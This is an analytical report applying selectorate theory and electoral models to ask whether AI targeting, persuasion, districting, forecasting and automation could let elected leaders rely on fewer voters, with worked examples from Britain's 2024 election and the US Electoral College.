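# Does AI reduce the number of voters that elected leaders must satisfy?

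## What is a winning coalition, and how might AI shrink it?

Selectorate theory is an account of how political leaders stay in office and how they spend public money to do so. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it around 2000 and set it out at book length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). It holds that leaders serve the people whose support keeps them in power. When there are many such people, good public policy is the cheapest way to please them, but when there are few, favours are cheaper. When democracies govern better, the theory's explanation is that their leaders have more people to please. It doesn't assume that democratic politicians are nicer.

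Artificial intelligence (AI) might let elected leaders stay in power with support from fewer voters, or while doing less for those voters, without anyone losing the right to vote. AI could help a party decide whom to pay, what to tell each voter and where to draw district boundaries. Automation could also make a state less dependent on its citizens' work. If the theory is right and these effects are large, government would get worse for most people without any change to the constitution.

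### Selectorate, coalition and the price of support

The selectorate (of size S) is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. In a democracy, it is the eligible voters. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) counts 197 barons and the pope as the selectorate in England in 1199, after Richard I died. The winning coalition (of size W) is the supporters a leader needs to take or keep office. W can be much smaller than S. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq had a vote, but he depended on the Republican Guard and his kinsmen to stay in power.

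"Needs" is the important word in that definition. Bill Clinton won the American presidency in 1992 with about 43 per cent of the vote, against 38 per cent for George Bush. The 2001 article leaves open whether his coalition was all of his voters or only as many as he needed to beat Bush. The second reading fits the theory better, since a leader can disappoint any supporters beyond that number and still win.

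Leaders win support by providing different kinds of benefits. A public good is a benefit that everyone receives if anyone does, such as clean air or defence. A private benefit, such as a job, a contract or immunity from prosecution, can be given only to chosen people. Elections also depend on group benefits, such as a local road, which are shared by everyone in one place or group and nobody outside it.

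The larger the winning coalition (W), the more ways a leader must split private rewards, and the more attractive public goods become by comparison. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) illustrate this in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* with a budget of $1,000. In a smaller version of their example, a leader of 100 people has 100 units to spend. A public good, such as clean water, costs all 100 and is worth 3 to each person. The leader could instead share the money equally among the coalition, giving each member 100/W. Members of a coalition of 10 would get 10 each and prefer the money, while members of a coalition of 50 would get 2 each and prefer the water. The two options are equal when 100/W = 3, so the coalition prefers the public good only when W exceeds 33.

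The water is worth buying whatever W is, since it produces 300 units of benefit for 100 units of cost. But a leader with a coalition of 20 will still hand out cash. Each of those 20 people gets 5 units of cash instead of 3 units of benefit from the water, so together they gain 40, while the other 80 people lose 240. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) give the general form. Suppose the public good costs p and is worth 1 to each of N citizens. Providing it is good policy whenever N is greater than p, but a coalition member prefers it to a share of the same money only if W is greater than p. When p is between W and N, the leader therefore hands out the money, even though the public good would produce more total benefit.

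The sudden switch at 33 comes from making the public good all-or-nothing. In the 2002 model, leaders can buy any mixture of public goods and private benefits, and the private share rises as W falls. The model also simplifies in ways that matter for elections. It assumes that all members of the selectorate carry equal weight and have the same tastes, and that all members of the coalition receive equal amounts. Real voters differ in all of these respects.

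The ratio of coalition to selectorate, W/S, also affects how loyal supporters are. A supporter who deserts to a challenger risks being left out later, because the challenger, once in office, will choose a lasting coalition from the people he gets on with best, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be. In the model, the deserter's chance of a place in that coalition is W/S. In a selectorate of 100, that chance is one in two if the coalition has 50 members and one in ten if it has 10. A supporter facing the worse odds will stay loyal for less, so the leader can spend less on the coalition and keep the difference. This is why, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out, leaders who wanted only to stay in office would choose a small coalition inside a large selectorate, which in practice means rigged elections with universal suffrage.

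If AI shrank W in a democracy, S would not change, so the ratio of W to S would fall too. The lower ratio may not add much to the effect of a smaller W, because an ordinary voter receives few private benefits and so has little to lose by switching, and a rival party may promise them as much or more.

### Shrinking without disenfranchising

W can be small even in a country with free elections and broad suffrage. The effective winning coalition is the set of voters a leader must satisfy in practice, given districts, turnout and party loyalty. The theory's founders described small ones long before AI. They wrote in 2001 that in many Indian constituencies a local patron could deliver a bloc of votes, so party leaders had to satisfy a few patrons and could neglect the many voters behind them. India scored a steady 0.75 on their index of coalition size, which runs from 0 to 1, while its democracy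 score was generally between 0.90 and 0.95. They saw the same pattern in Boss Tweed's New York, Mayor Daley's Chicago and Mexico under the PRI, the party that held the presidency until 2000.

The idea that a democracy can keep its suffrage and lose part of its winning coalition is old. The most relevant evidence on whether coalition size has the predicted effect on policy comes from differences within one country. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared Tanzanian districts under the same electoral rules. Districts with smaller winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road construction, while those with larger ones got better access to health care and more household electricity. This fits the theory, but the study counts roads as private goods. A road serves everyone who lives near it, which makes it a group benefit, so how well the results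 fit depends partly on how one classifies roads.

Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret because coalition size is difficult to separate from democracy itself. The 2001 index of coalition size and the standard democracy score had a correlation of 0.9995 among the most and least democratic countries, and 0.63 among those in between. If countries with large coalitions provide more public goods, the cause could therefore be some other feature of democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, have since built a replacement from V-Dem, a large database on political institutions, and tested it against eight indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government provision. Gallagher and Hanson, in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, object to the concepts as well as the measurement, arguing that "selectorate" and "winning coalition" mean little where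 no formal institutions govern a change of leader. That objection is mainly about autocracies, since one can at least count the votes where elections decide who governs.

### Three numbers that people run together

The claim that AI will let leaders ignore most voters could be about how many supporters a leader needs, how much the leader must spend to satisfy each one, or how much the leader loses by neglecting everyone else. In the 100-unit example, each of these numbers can change while the other two stay the same.

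If the number of supporters, W, falls from 50 to 25, each member's share of the cash rises from 2 to 4. That is more than the 3 the water is worth, so the leader switches to cash. A fall from 50 to 40 would not change policy, because each share would rise only to 2.5, which is still less than 3.

Better data can lower the cost of satisfying each supporter, which can change the leader's best offer even if W stays at 25. If the leader cannot tell supporters from other people and half the cash goes to non-supporters, the 25 supporters share 50 units and get 2 each, so the water is the better offer. With data good enough to identify them, the supporters get 4 each, and cash becomes the better offer.

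Persuasion can also lower the total a leader must spend on supporters, by reducing how much each one needs to be satisfied. If clever messages leave each supporter content with 1 unit, even a leader who needs 60 supporters can satisfy them with 60 units and keep 40, whereas the water would have used up the whole budget. This case is easy to overlook because it does not require a small coalition.

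The third number concerns the 75 people outside the coalition of 25. They work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and they can strike or revolt. Suppose that when the leader neglects them they strike, and the budget drops from 100 to 60. Each coalition member's share is then 2.4, and the leader does better to supply the water and keep everyone at work. If machines do most of that work, a strike might cost only 10 units. The share is then 3.6 and cash wins again. (The sizes of these losses are invented; what matters is whether the budget stays above 75, which is 25 times 3.)

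In the original model, people outside the winning coalition had no veto over the leader. *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, a later paper by Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, adds the possibility that they revolt. A leader who fears this can either supply more public goods to placate potential rebels or cut the public goods that help them organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. The threat of revolt can also change the coalition's size over time. According to Smith (2022), the theory implies that a leader who mainly fears a mass uprising will widen the coalition, and one who mainly fears a coup will narrow it. On that logic, anything that makes the public less dangerous to ignore removes one of the reasons for having a large coalition.

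An experiment showing that a chatbot changes people's minds is evidence about how much money or effort it takes to win each supporter, but not evidence that a government needs fewer supporters.

### Five ways AI might matter

There are five main routes by which AI could change one of these numbers.

| Channel | Number it changes | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted benefits | Cost of satisfying each supporter | Better data on who supports the party, so that less money goes to people it does not need |
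| Targeted messages | Cost of satisfying each supporter | Cheap personal persuasion that stands in for part of the benefit |
| Districting | Number of supporters needed | Boundaries that turn fewer votes into a majority of seats |
| Turnout | Number of supporters needed | Better predictions of which opponents will stay at home, and of what would keep them there |
| Voters' economic role | Cost of neglecting everyone else | Machines that do the work, so that strikes, lost taxes and refusals to serve hurt the state less |

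This report sorts by main effect, though the categories overlap somewhat. For instance, a message that persuades an opposing voter to stay home belongs under turnout, because it lowers the number of votes needed to win.

Writers have argued for different rows of this table, mostly without using the terms W and S. The last row has received the most attention. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve human interests largely because they need people, for example as officials and soldiers, and that AI could weaken this link by taking over those roles. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by reviewing research on why elites extended the vote. The reasons he finds include mass armies and the rising value of educated workers, and he expects automation to erode both.

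*Extreme Power Concentration* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that as income shifts from labour to capital, states would rely less on taxing wages and come to resemble oil states, which can fund themselves without their citizens' work. Another LessWrong essay, *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* (2026), distinguishes AI that manipulates information inside a political system from AI that changes how much power citizens have over their rulers.

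Most of these writers worry about a larger change than a narrower coalition. Von Knebel's end point is dictatorships replacing democracies. In his discussion paper *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes human-level AI breaking democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. A democracy that keeps holding elections while its leaders attend to fewer people is a milder possibility, and it would need less technological change.

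*Polarization by Design* (2025) starts from the fact that elites in a democracy need enough public support for the policies they want. They can accept existing opinions or pay to change them, and AI makes changing them much cheaper. The political economist Mick Moore writes about digital media more broadly in *Is Your Vote Losing Value?* He distinguishes instrumental voting, which aims to influence the outcome, from expressive voting, which declares an identity or a set of values, and he argues that social media push people towards the expressive kind. In selectorate terms, a purely expressive voter takes few resources to satisfy, since a leader can keep that vote with words. Moore stresses that many people have always voted this way, so AI could at most add to their number.

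Districting and turnout manipulation are much older than computers, and the reasons to worry about them come from research on elections. The question is how much more precise AI makes these methods, which already work.

*Targeting Loyalty*, by the Madrid political scientist Héctor Martínez Pérez, directly examines how AI affects targeted benefits, but in autocracies rather than democracies. He argues that autocrats have paid for universal welfare partly because they could not see who was loyal, and that AI surveillance lets them identify loyal people and pay selectively. Across 65 authoritarian regimes between 2000 and 2023, he finds that AI surveillance reduces universal welfare and increases clientelism, the exchange of favours for political support. This corresponds to repairing the leak in the 100-unit example.

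Martínez Pérez (2026) has also produced what appears to be the only direct estimate of AI's effect on coalition size. *When Algorithms Replace Parties* uses the same 65 regimes and finds that ruling coalitions shrink when a regime adopts AI surveillance such as facial recognition or predictive policing. He argues that members of the elite who know the ruler is watching hide their opinions and talk less to one another, so they can no longer bargain as a group and the ruler can do without some of them. The regressions include fixed effects for regime and year, so they in effect compare each regime with itself over time, after removing changes common to all regimes in a given year. This does not rule out reverse causation, in which a ruler who has already decided to shrink his coalition adopts surveillance to help him do it.

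Even if the estimate is right, it is hard to apply to elections. In Martínez Pérez's account, the people who lose their place in the coalition are party notables whom a dictator can watch and dismiss. An elected leader cannot dismiss voters, and the secret ballot hides how they voted. No study seems to have estimated AI's effect on the size of the winning coalition in a democracy. The existing country-level indices may be too coarse to measure it, since a party could come to need noticeably fewer voters without any change in the suffrage or the electoral rules.

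## How few voters can already elect a government?

Under the rules that Britain, Canada and India use, a party can win control of parliament with about a quarter of the votes. Each district elects one member, and the candidate with the most votes wins. If two parties compete in 100 districts and 1,000 people vote in each, a party that gets 501 votes in 51 districts and none in the other 49 wins a majority of the seats with 25,551 of the 100,000 votes. With more and larger districts, the share needed approaches a quarter, which is half the votes in half the districts.

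At 60 per cent turnout, a quarter of the votes cast comes from 15 per cent of eligible voters, who could in principle choose the government.

Extra parties reduce the number of votes needed to win. When three parties are level in a district, the winner needs just over a third of the vote, so the national minimum is a sixth of votes cast, or 10 per cent of eligible voters at the same turnout. With four parties it is an eighth, or 7.5 per cent. Uneven turnout can lower the minimum much further, because a district elects its member however few people vote. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy describes a hypothetical election in which only one person votes in each state that the winner carries, and the winner gets 0.0000268 per cent of the vote.

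Proportional representation (PR) raises the number of voters needed to elect a government. Parties win seats roughly in proportion to their votes, so a majority of seats takes about half of all votes, double the minimum for single-member districts. *Electoral Systems and Inequalities in Government Interventions* (Genicot, Bouton and Castanheira, 2019) describes this as one of the main reasons economists expect PR governments to spread their spending more widely.

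They also show how that expectation can fail. Suppose most people vote in one district and few do in another. With single-member districts, a party has to win each district separately, so the low-turnout district still gets its share of spending. Under PR, a vote counts the same wherever it is cast, so the party gains more by spending where more people vote. A larger coalition can therefore leave out people whom a smaller one would have served.

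*The Logic of Political Survival* appears to contradict itself on whether proportional representation makes the winning coalition smaller than single-member districts do. The main text says that, ignoring turnout, the coalition in a two-party, single-member system is a quarter of the selectorate, and that under many proportional systems it can be much smaller. But the book also predicts, in a note, that parliaments elected from party lists will behave like directly elected presidencies, and that single-member parliaments will behave as if they had smaller coalitions than either.

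The two passages may be counting different people. A prime minister whose own party won 20 per cent of the vote needs those voters directly, but he also needs partner parties, which need their own voters. Counting only the first group gives less than a quarter of the vote, while counting everyone behind the government gives about half. The second count seems better, because a partner party whose voters are unhappy has a reason to bring the government down. Under that count, the number of parties in government also matters. The model in *How Do Electoral Rules Shape Party Structures, Government Coalitions, and Economic Policies?* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 2003) predicts that single-party government is more common where elections are not proportional.

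### The Electoral College

Americans choose their president through 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 of them. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electors to the candidate with the most votes there. Petzold (2023) calculates in *Electoral College Pathologies* that the 39 smallest states and the District of Columbia have exactly 270 electors and 43 per cent of the population. A candidate who took just over half the vote in each of them, and none anywhere else, would become president with 22 per cent of the national vote. With three candidates the minimum is 15 per cent, and with four it is 11.

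Petzold assumes that votes are proportional to population. In *How Low Can the Popular Vote Go?*, Chartier, Danielson and colleagues (2020) instead used the votes actually cast in each state and had a computer search for the winning combination of states that needed the fewest votes. The minimum was 22 per cent of the popular vote for 2008 and just over 21 per cent for 2012 and 2016.

These figures are somewhat below a quarter because small states have more electors per person than large ones. But most of the gap between the minimum and half the vote comes from the winner-take-all rule, as it does in parliamentary systems with single-member districts.

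Nobody has come close to winning the presidency this way, because a candidate strong enough to carry 40 small contests will also get millions of votes in the contests they lose. In 2016, Donald Trump got about 346,000 votes in New Hampshire but won no electors there, because he lost the state by 0.4 points. Winners usually get around half the national vote. The candidate with the most votes has lost five of 59 elections, according to *The Electoral College*, a University of Chicago research guide (Strömberg, 2024).

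### Britain in 2024

Britain has come closer to the minimum. At the general election of July 2024, Labour won 411 of 650 seats (63.2 per cent) with 33.7 per cent of the vote. Miori and Green point out in *The Most Disproportionate UK Election* that no party had formed a majority government on so small a share since the war. Labour's share was only 1.6 points higher than in 2019, when it lost badly, and because turnout had fallen, it received about 560,000 fewer votes than it had then.

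By the count in UK Parliament's *Results for a UK general election on 4 July 2024 Great Britain*, 9,708,716 people voted Labour, out of 48,247,224 on the register. That is 20 per cent of registered voters. Many eligible people are not on the register, or are on it incorrectly: about 8.2 million, by the estimate in the Electoral Reform Society's *A System Out of Step* (2024). Adding them brings Labour's share down to about 17 per cent of the people with a right to vote. (The society campaigns for PR, but its figures for votes and seats match the official ones.)

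Small parties were a major reason that so few votes could win a seat. The average constituency had 3.4 effective parties, a count that weights parties by their share of the vote, up from 2.4 at earlier elections, according to research by the political scientist Hannah Bunting in the University of Exeter's *Small changes in turnout could substantially alter election results in the future* (2025). The winner got less than half the vote in 554 seats, and less than 40 per cent in 266. Miori and Green stress that Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, contributed by taking Conservative votes. In a handful of seats, Labour beat a sitting Conservative even though its own share had fallen.

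Labour could have won the same seats with about 4.4 million of its 9.7 million votes, or 10,700 for each seat. The Electoral Reform Society took away the votes for Labour in seats it lost and the votes it didn't need in seats it won, which left 45.2 per cent of the total. Labour beat the Conservatives in Hendon, in north London, by 15 votes, so it could have spared 14 of its supporters there. In Bootle, near Liverpool, it won by 21,983 and could have spared 21,982.

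Even that is more than Labour needed to govern, because it won 411 seats and a majority takes only 326. At 10,700 votes a seat, 326 seats would take about 3.5 million votes, or 7 per cent of registered voters. That share is lower than the 15 per cent in the two-party example because many seats had three or four serious contenders.

The table compares these groups with the voters campaigns chase hardest, the persuadable ones in swing constituencies (districts that either main party could win). Their number is a rough estimate. Up to 12 per cent of the electorate was still undecided in the final week, and winners took 115 seats by 5 points or less. If undecided voters were spread evenly across the country, about a million of them lived in those seats.

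| Group, Britain 2024 | People | Share of registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who voted Labour | 9.7 million | 20% |
| Arithmetic minimum with two parties (a quarter of votes cast) | 7.2 million | 15% |
| Labour votes needed to win its 411 seats | 4.4 million | 9% |
| Labour votes needed for 326 seats, at the same average | 3.5 million | 7% |
| Undecided voters in the 115 closest seats | 1.0 million | 2% |

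An estimate of how many voters a British government must satisfy could be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent of the register, depending on which of three groups is counted. The arithmetic minimum depends on the rules and the number of parties, and is the same whoever wins. The Labour vote applies to one election and is known only after the count. The undecided voters are those a party might still persuade.

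Under proportional representation, the same electorate would have produced a much larger coalition. The Electoral Reform Society modelled the 2024 election under three proportional systems. Labour's total fell to 194 seats with party lists, and to at most 282 under a mixed system that keeps many single-member districts. It would have needed partners in every case. With party lists, Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens together would have had 355 seats, or 55 per cent, which takes roughly 55 per cent of the vote to win.

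Britain's 2024 result was an unplanned effect of how parties' supporters were spread across constituencies. Parties that draw the boundaries themselves can deliberately get closer to the minimum number of voters needed to elect a government. Where the real contest for a safe seat is a party primary, even fewer voters choose the member.

### Are swing voters the whole coalition?

Journalists and campaigners often say that a few swing voters in a few places decide elections and that politicians can ignore everyone else. The 2020 American election seems to support this. Joe Biden led by seven million votes nationally, but Petzold calculates that about 43,000 more votes for Trump in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin would have tied the Electoral College. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president, and Strömberg thinks it would most likely have chosen Trump.

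But 43,000 was the size of Biden's lead in those three states, and his coalition there was far larger. In Arizona he won by 1,672,143 votes to 1,661,686. He needed 1,661,687 of those votes, one more than Trump received, and could have won without the other 10,456. Most of the supporters he needed were presumably core voters, people firmly attached to one party.

Core voters matter as well as swing voters because, contrary to what people assume, they may stay at home. If 10,458 of Biden's supporters in Arizona had done so, about one in 160 of them, he would have lost the state. A swing voter who switches to the other side does twice as much damage as a core voter who abstains, since the party loses a vote and its rival gains one, but there are usually many more core voters.

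Suppose a district of 100 people contains 40 core voters for the governing party and 10 swing voters. If the party neglects its core voters and one in ten of them stays at home, its lead falls by four. To make that up, it must win over two swing voters who would otherwise have backed the other side, which is a fifth of all the swing voters in the district. A promise that pleases swing voters and annoys the party's own supporters can easily lose more votes than it gains. (A party can also try to keep the other side's core voters at home.)

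The argument is weaker for core voters in safe seats, the districts that one party is almost certain to win. Labour's 2024 result shows that a party can lose many of these voters and still win. It lost support in seats where it had a big majority but gained it in closer ones, and it doubled its number of MPs. More in Common, a British research group, describes Labour as having lost votes where it could do so and still hold the seat. Even so, a party can lose too many of them. Labour lost Blackburn, which it had held for decades, to an independent by 132 votes.

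Governments also seem to take some account of voters outside the contested places when they set policy. The economists Ma and McLaren estimate that American trade policy gives a voter in a non-swing state 77 per cent as much weight as a voter in a swing state. If swing voters in swing states were the whole coalition, the figure should be close to zero. But it could be higher for other reasons, such as the power of Congress, whose members come from every state.

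### Not knowing who will decide

A leader who knew exactly who would vote, and how, could satisfy only the group of voters that was easiest to satisfy and large enough to win. Leaders have to decide policy without knowing this, and in Britain they would recently have guessed very badly. In 2024, 46 seats were won by less than 2 points, and in 39 of them the 2019 margin had been over 20 points, according to the House of Commons Library's *A large rise in marginal seats*. In South West Norfolk, the Conservatives went from a 50-point lead to losing by 630 votes. The Electoral Reform Society counted 111 seats that one party had held for more than a century, and 46 of them changed hands.

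A Conservative strategist in 2020 who ignored the voters in every seat with a 20-point lead would have missed most of the seats that turned out to be closest, so it was prudent to do something for voters in all the seats with such leads.

How much a party should do for each seat depends on how accurate its forecasts are. Suppose one party's forecasts of its lead in a seat are typically off by 10 points and another's by 4, and that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The table shows the chance, under each forecast, that the seat ends up within one point of a tie.

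| Forecast lead | Typical error of 10 points | Typical error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 8.0% | 19.7% |
| 10 points | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 20 points | 1.1% | almost 0 |

With poor forecasts, a seat where the party leads by 10 points is 60 per cent as likely to be close as one where the parties are level, so it deserves a good deal of attention. With good forecasts, it is less than 5 per cent as likely, and the party can mostly ignore it. The voters in that seat have become less important because the party knows more about them, although neither they nor the electoral rules have changed.

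A leader who is unsure of the result also wants more supporters than a bare majority. In a two-candidate national vote, a leader whose forecasts have a typical error of 3 points needs an expected 55 per cent of the vote to have a 95 per cent chance of winning. If the typical error is 1 point, 51.6 per cent is enough. The better forecasts therefore let the leader do without the support of about 3.3 per cent of voters, with the same chance of winning.

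A close seat also has to matter to the national result. Hendon was the closest seat in Britain in 2024, but losing it would still have left Labour with 410 of 650 seats. *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy* (Strömberg, 2008) models how presidential candidates divide their time among states to maximise their chance of winning. Candidates in the model do best by visiting the states most likely to be both close and decisive in the whole election. The correlation between the visits the model recommended and the visits candidates made in 2000 and 2004 was 0.9, so campaigns seem to follow this logic.

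There is some evidence that better forecasting has already narrowed politicians' attention. In 1976, presidential candidates made 12 per cent of their visits to California and 10 per cent to New York, but in 2020 they visited neither state. Strömberg finds that inequality in visits per voter, measured by the Gini coefficient, more than doubled between those elections. Candidates now regularly ignore three out of four states. He attributes the change to states becoming more firmly Republican or Democratic and to better polling, which lets campaigns work out early which states they can safely ignore.

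This is the best precedent for how AI might change the size of the coalition through prediction alone, but it has limits. It concerns ordinary opinion polls, and Strömberg's guide doesn't separate the effect of polling from that of polarisation. A candidate can also cancel a rally in a state that no longer looks close much more easily than a government can abandon a half-built railway.

Forecasts go wrong partly because parties don't know what voters think now, and partly because voters later change their minds. AI could help a great deal with the first problem by combining polls with other data to estimate opinion street by street. It can probably do less about the second. Miori and Green trace the Conservative collapse to events such as the scandals over lockdown parties in Downing Street and the market reaction to the autumn 2022 budget. Even a party that knew every voter's opinions in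 early 2020 could not have predicted either from that knowledge.

Many British voters have changed parties since the 2024 election. Reform UK won five seats then, but the Electoral Reform Society reports a later YouGov projection in which it wins 41.7 per cent of seats with 26 per cent of the vote. When support can shift this much, a government choosing where to build hospitals four years before an election still has reason to please people in a wide range of places. Better forecasts are more likely to narrow the range of voters it tries to please in the last few months, when most people have settled on a party and the government can still move money and messages quickly.

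## When does serving a few voters beat serving all of them?

A party that can win with a quarter of the votes might still prefer to please everybody. The choice depends largely on what a rival could offer a smaller group. Economists have studied it by treating an election as an auction in which parties bid for votes using the same public budget.

*The Provision of Public Goods Under Alternative Electoral Incentives* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2001) has the simplest model. The government has one unit of money for each voter. A party can promise to spend all of it on a public good worth G to every voter, or promise different sums to different voters. The voters are identical, have no loyalty to either party and know that the winner will keep its promises, so each votes for whichever party offers them more.

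Suppose each party has a budget of 1 per voter, and one party promises a public good worth 1.5 to each voter. The other party can offer slightly more than 1.5 to slightly fewer than two-thirds of the voters, give the rest nothing, and win easily. If the good is worth 1.75, the rival can still outbid it for just under four-sevenths of the voters, which is a majority. Once the good is worth more than 2, the rival can't afford to outbid it for half the voters, so it loses.

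A party that needs a fraction w of the voters can outbid a public good worth G to each voter by promising slightly more than G to each voter it needs. This costs slightly more than w × G per head of population, out of a budget of 1, so the party can afford it whenever G is below 1/w. That limit is 2 under majority rule, where w is a half, and 4 where half the votes in half the districts are enough to win, because w is then a quarter. Lizzeri and Persico derive the same two limits. The same calculation applies to the 100-unit example from selectorate theory, in which a coalition preferred water worth 3 only if it contained more than a third of the population.

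None of these promises depends on how a person votes, so the secret ballot is no obstacle to them. (A prize for whichever area gives a party the most support works differently.)

### What parties promise below the limit

Parties sometimes promise a public good even when it is worth less than the limit, because a rival can also beat any plan for handing out cash. The rival can promise nothing to a few of the people whom the plan favours and use the money saved to promise everyone else slightly more. Since a party can beat any promise it can predict, each party chooses at random between the public good and cash in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

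The table shows the probability that voters get the public good. In the middle column, the parties share power in proportion to their votes, which is how Lizzeri and Persico model proportional representation.

| Value of the public good, which costs 1 | National vote, winner takes all | Power shared in proportion to votes | Half the votes in half the districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 1/2 | G − 1 | At most 1/2 |
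| Between 2 and 4 | Certain | Certain | At most 1/2 |
| Above 4 | Certain | Certain | Certain |

When the water is worth 3 to each voter, the average voter does worse if a party needs fewer voters to win. In a national vote, both parties promise the water, so every voter gets 3. With districts, voters get the water at most half the time and otherwise receive cash worth 1 on average, so the average voter gets at most 2.

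The first two columns differ because a winner who takes everything gains nothing from a larger majority. A candidate who outbids a good worth 1.9 wins the election just as surely as one who outbids a good worth 1.1. But where parties share power, a rival who outbids a good worth 1.9 gets less than 53 per cent of the vote, barely better than a tie. Parties therefore have less reason to outbid the good, and they promise it 90 per cent of the time. For goods worth less than 1.5, sharing power produces the public good less often than winner-take-all does.

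When the parties do promise cash, they divide the voters into two halves. With a public good worth 1.5, the favoured half get between 1.5 and 2 each, and the others get between nothing and 0.5. The gap widens as the public good becomes more valuable, since a favoured voter must get more than the good is worth. Every voter would prefer a guaranteed public good before the campaign, but afterwards the favoured half would refuse to swap their cash for it.

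The working paper *Efficiency, Welfare, and Political Competition* reaches a more encouraging result, in which parties still move money between voters but also supply public goods efficiently. The difference seems to lie in what the government can tax. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, the public good uses up all the available money. Suppose instead that voters have other income, which a party can tax person by person. If one party offers only cash and leaves out a good that costs 1 per voter and is worth 1.5 to each, a rival can supply the good and then tax or pay each voter so that everyone ends up 0.5 better off than under the cash plan, with the same pattern of winners and losers. A voter who would have received nothing, for example, gets 1.5 worth of water and pays a tax of 1.

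Real governments cannot set taxes that precisely, so they can't always tax back what a public good is worth to the people they want to neglect. Lizzeri and Persico also report that their conclusions hold when parties can combine public goods with cash. The disagreement still matters for AI, because if AI let a state tailor taxes as finely as benefits, elections might produce enough clean air and defence while dividing everything else very unequally.

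### Unequal promises to identical voters

Parties have a reason to favour some voters even when no public good is at stake. In Myerson (1993), *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*, candidates compete only by dividing money among identical voters, with an average of 1 per voter. If one candidate offers everyone 1, a rival can easily win by offering nothing to one voter in 100 and 1.01 to each of the other 99.

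With two candidates, in equilibrium each draws every voter's offer at random, with all amounts between 0 and 2 equally likely. Against a candidate who does this, an offer of 0.5 wins a voter a quarter of the time and an offer of 1.5 wins three-quarters of the time. Up to an offer of 2, each unit of money buys the same expected number of votes whichever voter it goes to, so the opponent cannot do better with a different plan. Although the voters are otherwise identical, a quarter of them end up with an offer below 0.5 and another quarter with one above 1.5.

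Extra candidates make the offers more unequal. With three or more, an offer has to beat the best of several others, so a candidate does better by giving up on more voters and bidding high for the rest. With K candidates and one vote per voter, the fraction of voters who get an offer below x is (x/K) raised to the power 1/(K − 1).

| Candidates | Highest offer | Middle voter's offer | Worse-off half's share of the money |
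|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.31 | 3% |

More candidates also make it easier to beat a promise of a public good by promising favors to some of the voters. Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, uses a measure he credits to the political scientist Gary Cox: the largest fraction of voters whose wishes every candidate can neglect. All the candidates promise a public good only if the ratio of its value to its cost is more than 1 divided by that fraction. When each voter has one vote and there are K serious candidates, the fraction is 1/K, so the good must be worth more than K times its cost. Under approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, the fraction is a half however many candidates run, so the good must be worth more than twice its cost.

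Myerson's real-world example is Brazil, where each voter picks one candidate from a party's list for the legislature. Candidates of the same party compete for these votes. Each concentrates on a narrow base and may care little about the party's other supporters. Genicot and colleagues cite similar evidence from India, where governments provide fewer public goods as the number of parties rises.

Dividing the electorate into districts also leads candidates to favor fewer voters. When Lizzeri and Persico add districts to Myerson's two-candidate model, candidates promise a lot of money to some districts and little to others, then divide each district's money unequally among its voters. The highest offer doubles from 2 to 4 times an equal share. About 60 per cent of voters get less than an equal share, compared with 50 per cent in a national vote.

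This doesn't settle which electoral system treats voters more equally. According to Giertz's *Distributive consequences of plurality voting versus proportional representation*, the candidates in Myerson's model make the same promises under both systems, but with the same number of parties, incomes after the election are more unequal under plurality voting. But proportional systems tend to have more parties, and with more than five, incomes in the model are slightly more unequal than under plurality voting with two.

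The evidence is similarly mixed. Genicot and colleagues report that most studies of government accounts find less targeted spending under proportional representation. But those studies differ in whether they classify spending on things such as roads as a public good or a favour to one area. When Genicot and colleagues used local experts' judgements of how targeted each country's spending was, they found no significant difference between electoral systems.

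### Swing voters or core voters?

In Myerson's model, luck determines who gets the large offers, but real parties know something about their voters and can choose who gets them. In *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1987), voters care about money but also lean towards one party because of its other policies or its leaders. The two parties can estimate these leanings but cannot observe them exactly. A little more money therefore makes a voter somewhat more likely to choose the party offering it, whereas in Myerson's model it could win the voter outright.

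Each party starts with the people closest to indifference between the parties, because a small sum is most likely to change their vote. As the party promises them more, each extra dollar matters less to them, and eventually the next dollar would win more votes elsewhere. A party's plan is best when an extra dollar would win the same number of votes in every group. Both parties make this calculation with the same information, so they make identical promises.

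In a standard version of the model, the money a group gets per head is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that a member votes for a given party. This version assumes that doubling what a voter has halves the value of an extra unit, and that the parties' uncertainty follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. Suppose three groups of equal size vote for the left-wing party 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time, and there is an average of 1 per head to distribute. Both parties then give 1.74 to each person in the middle group and 0.63 to each person in the other two, so firm supporters of either side get less than an equal share but still get something.

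Lindbeck and Weibull apply this to income. If low-income voters lean towards one party and high-income voters towards the other, both parties court middle-income voters, who can end up with the highest net incomes.

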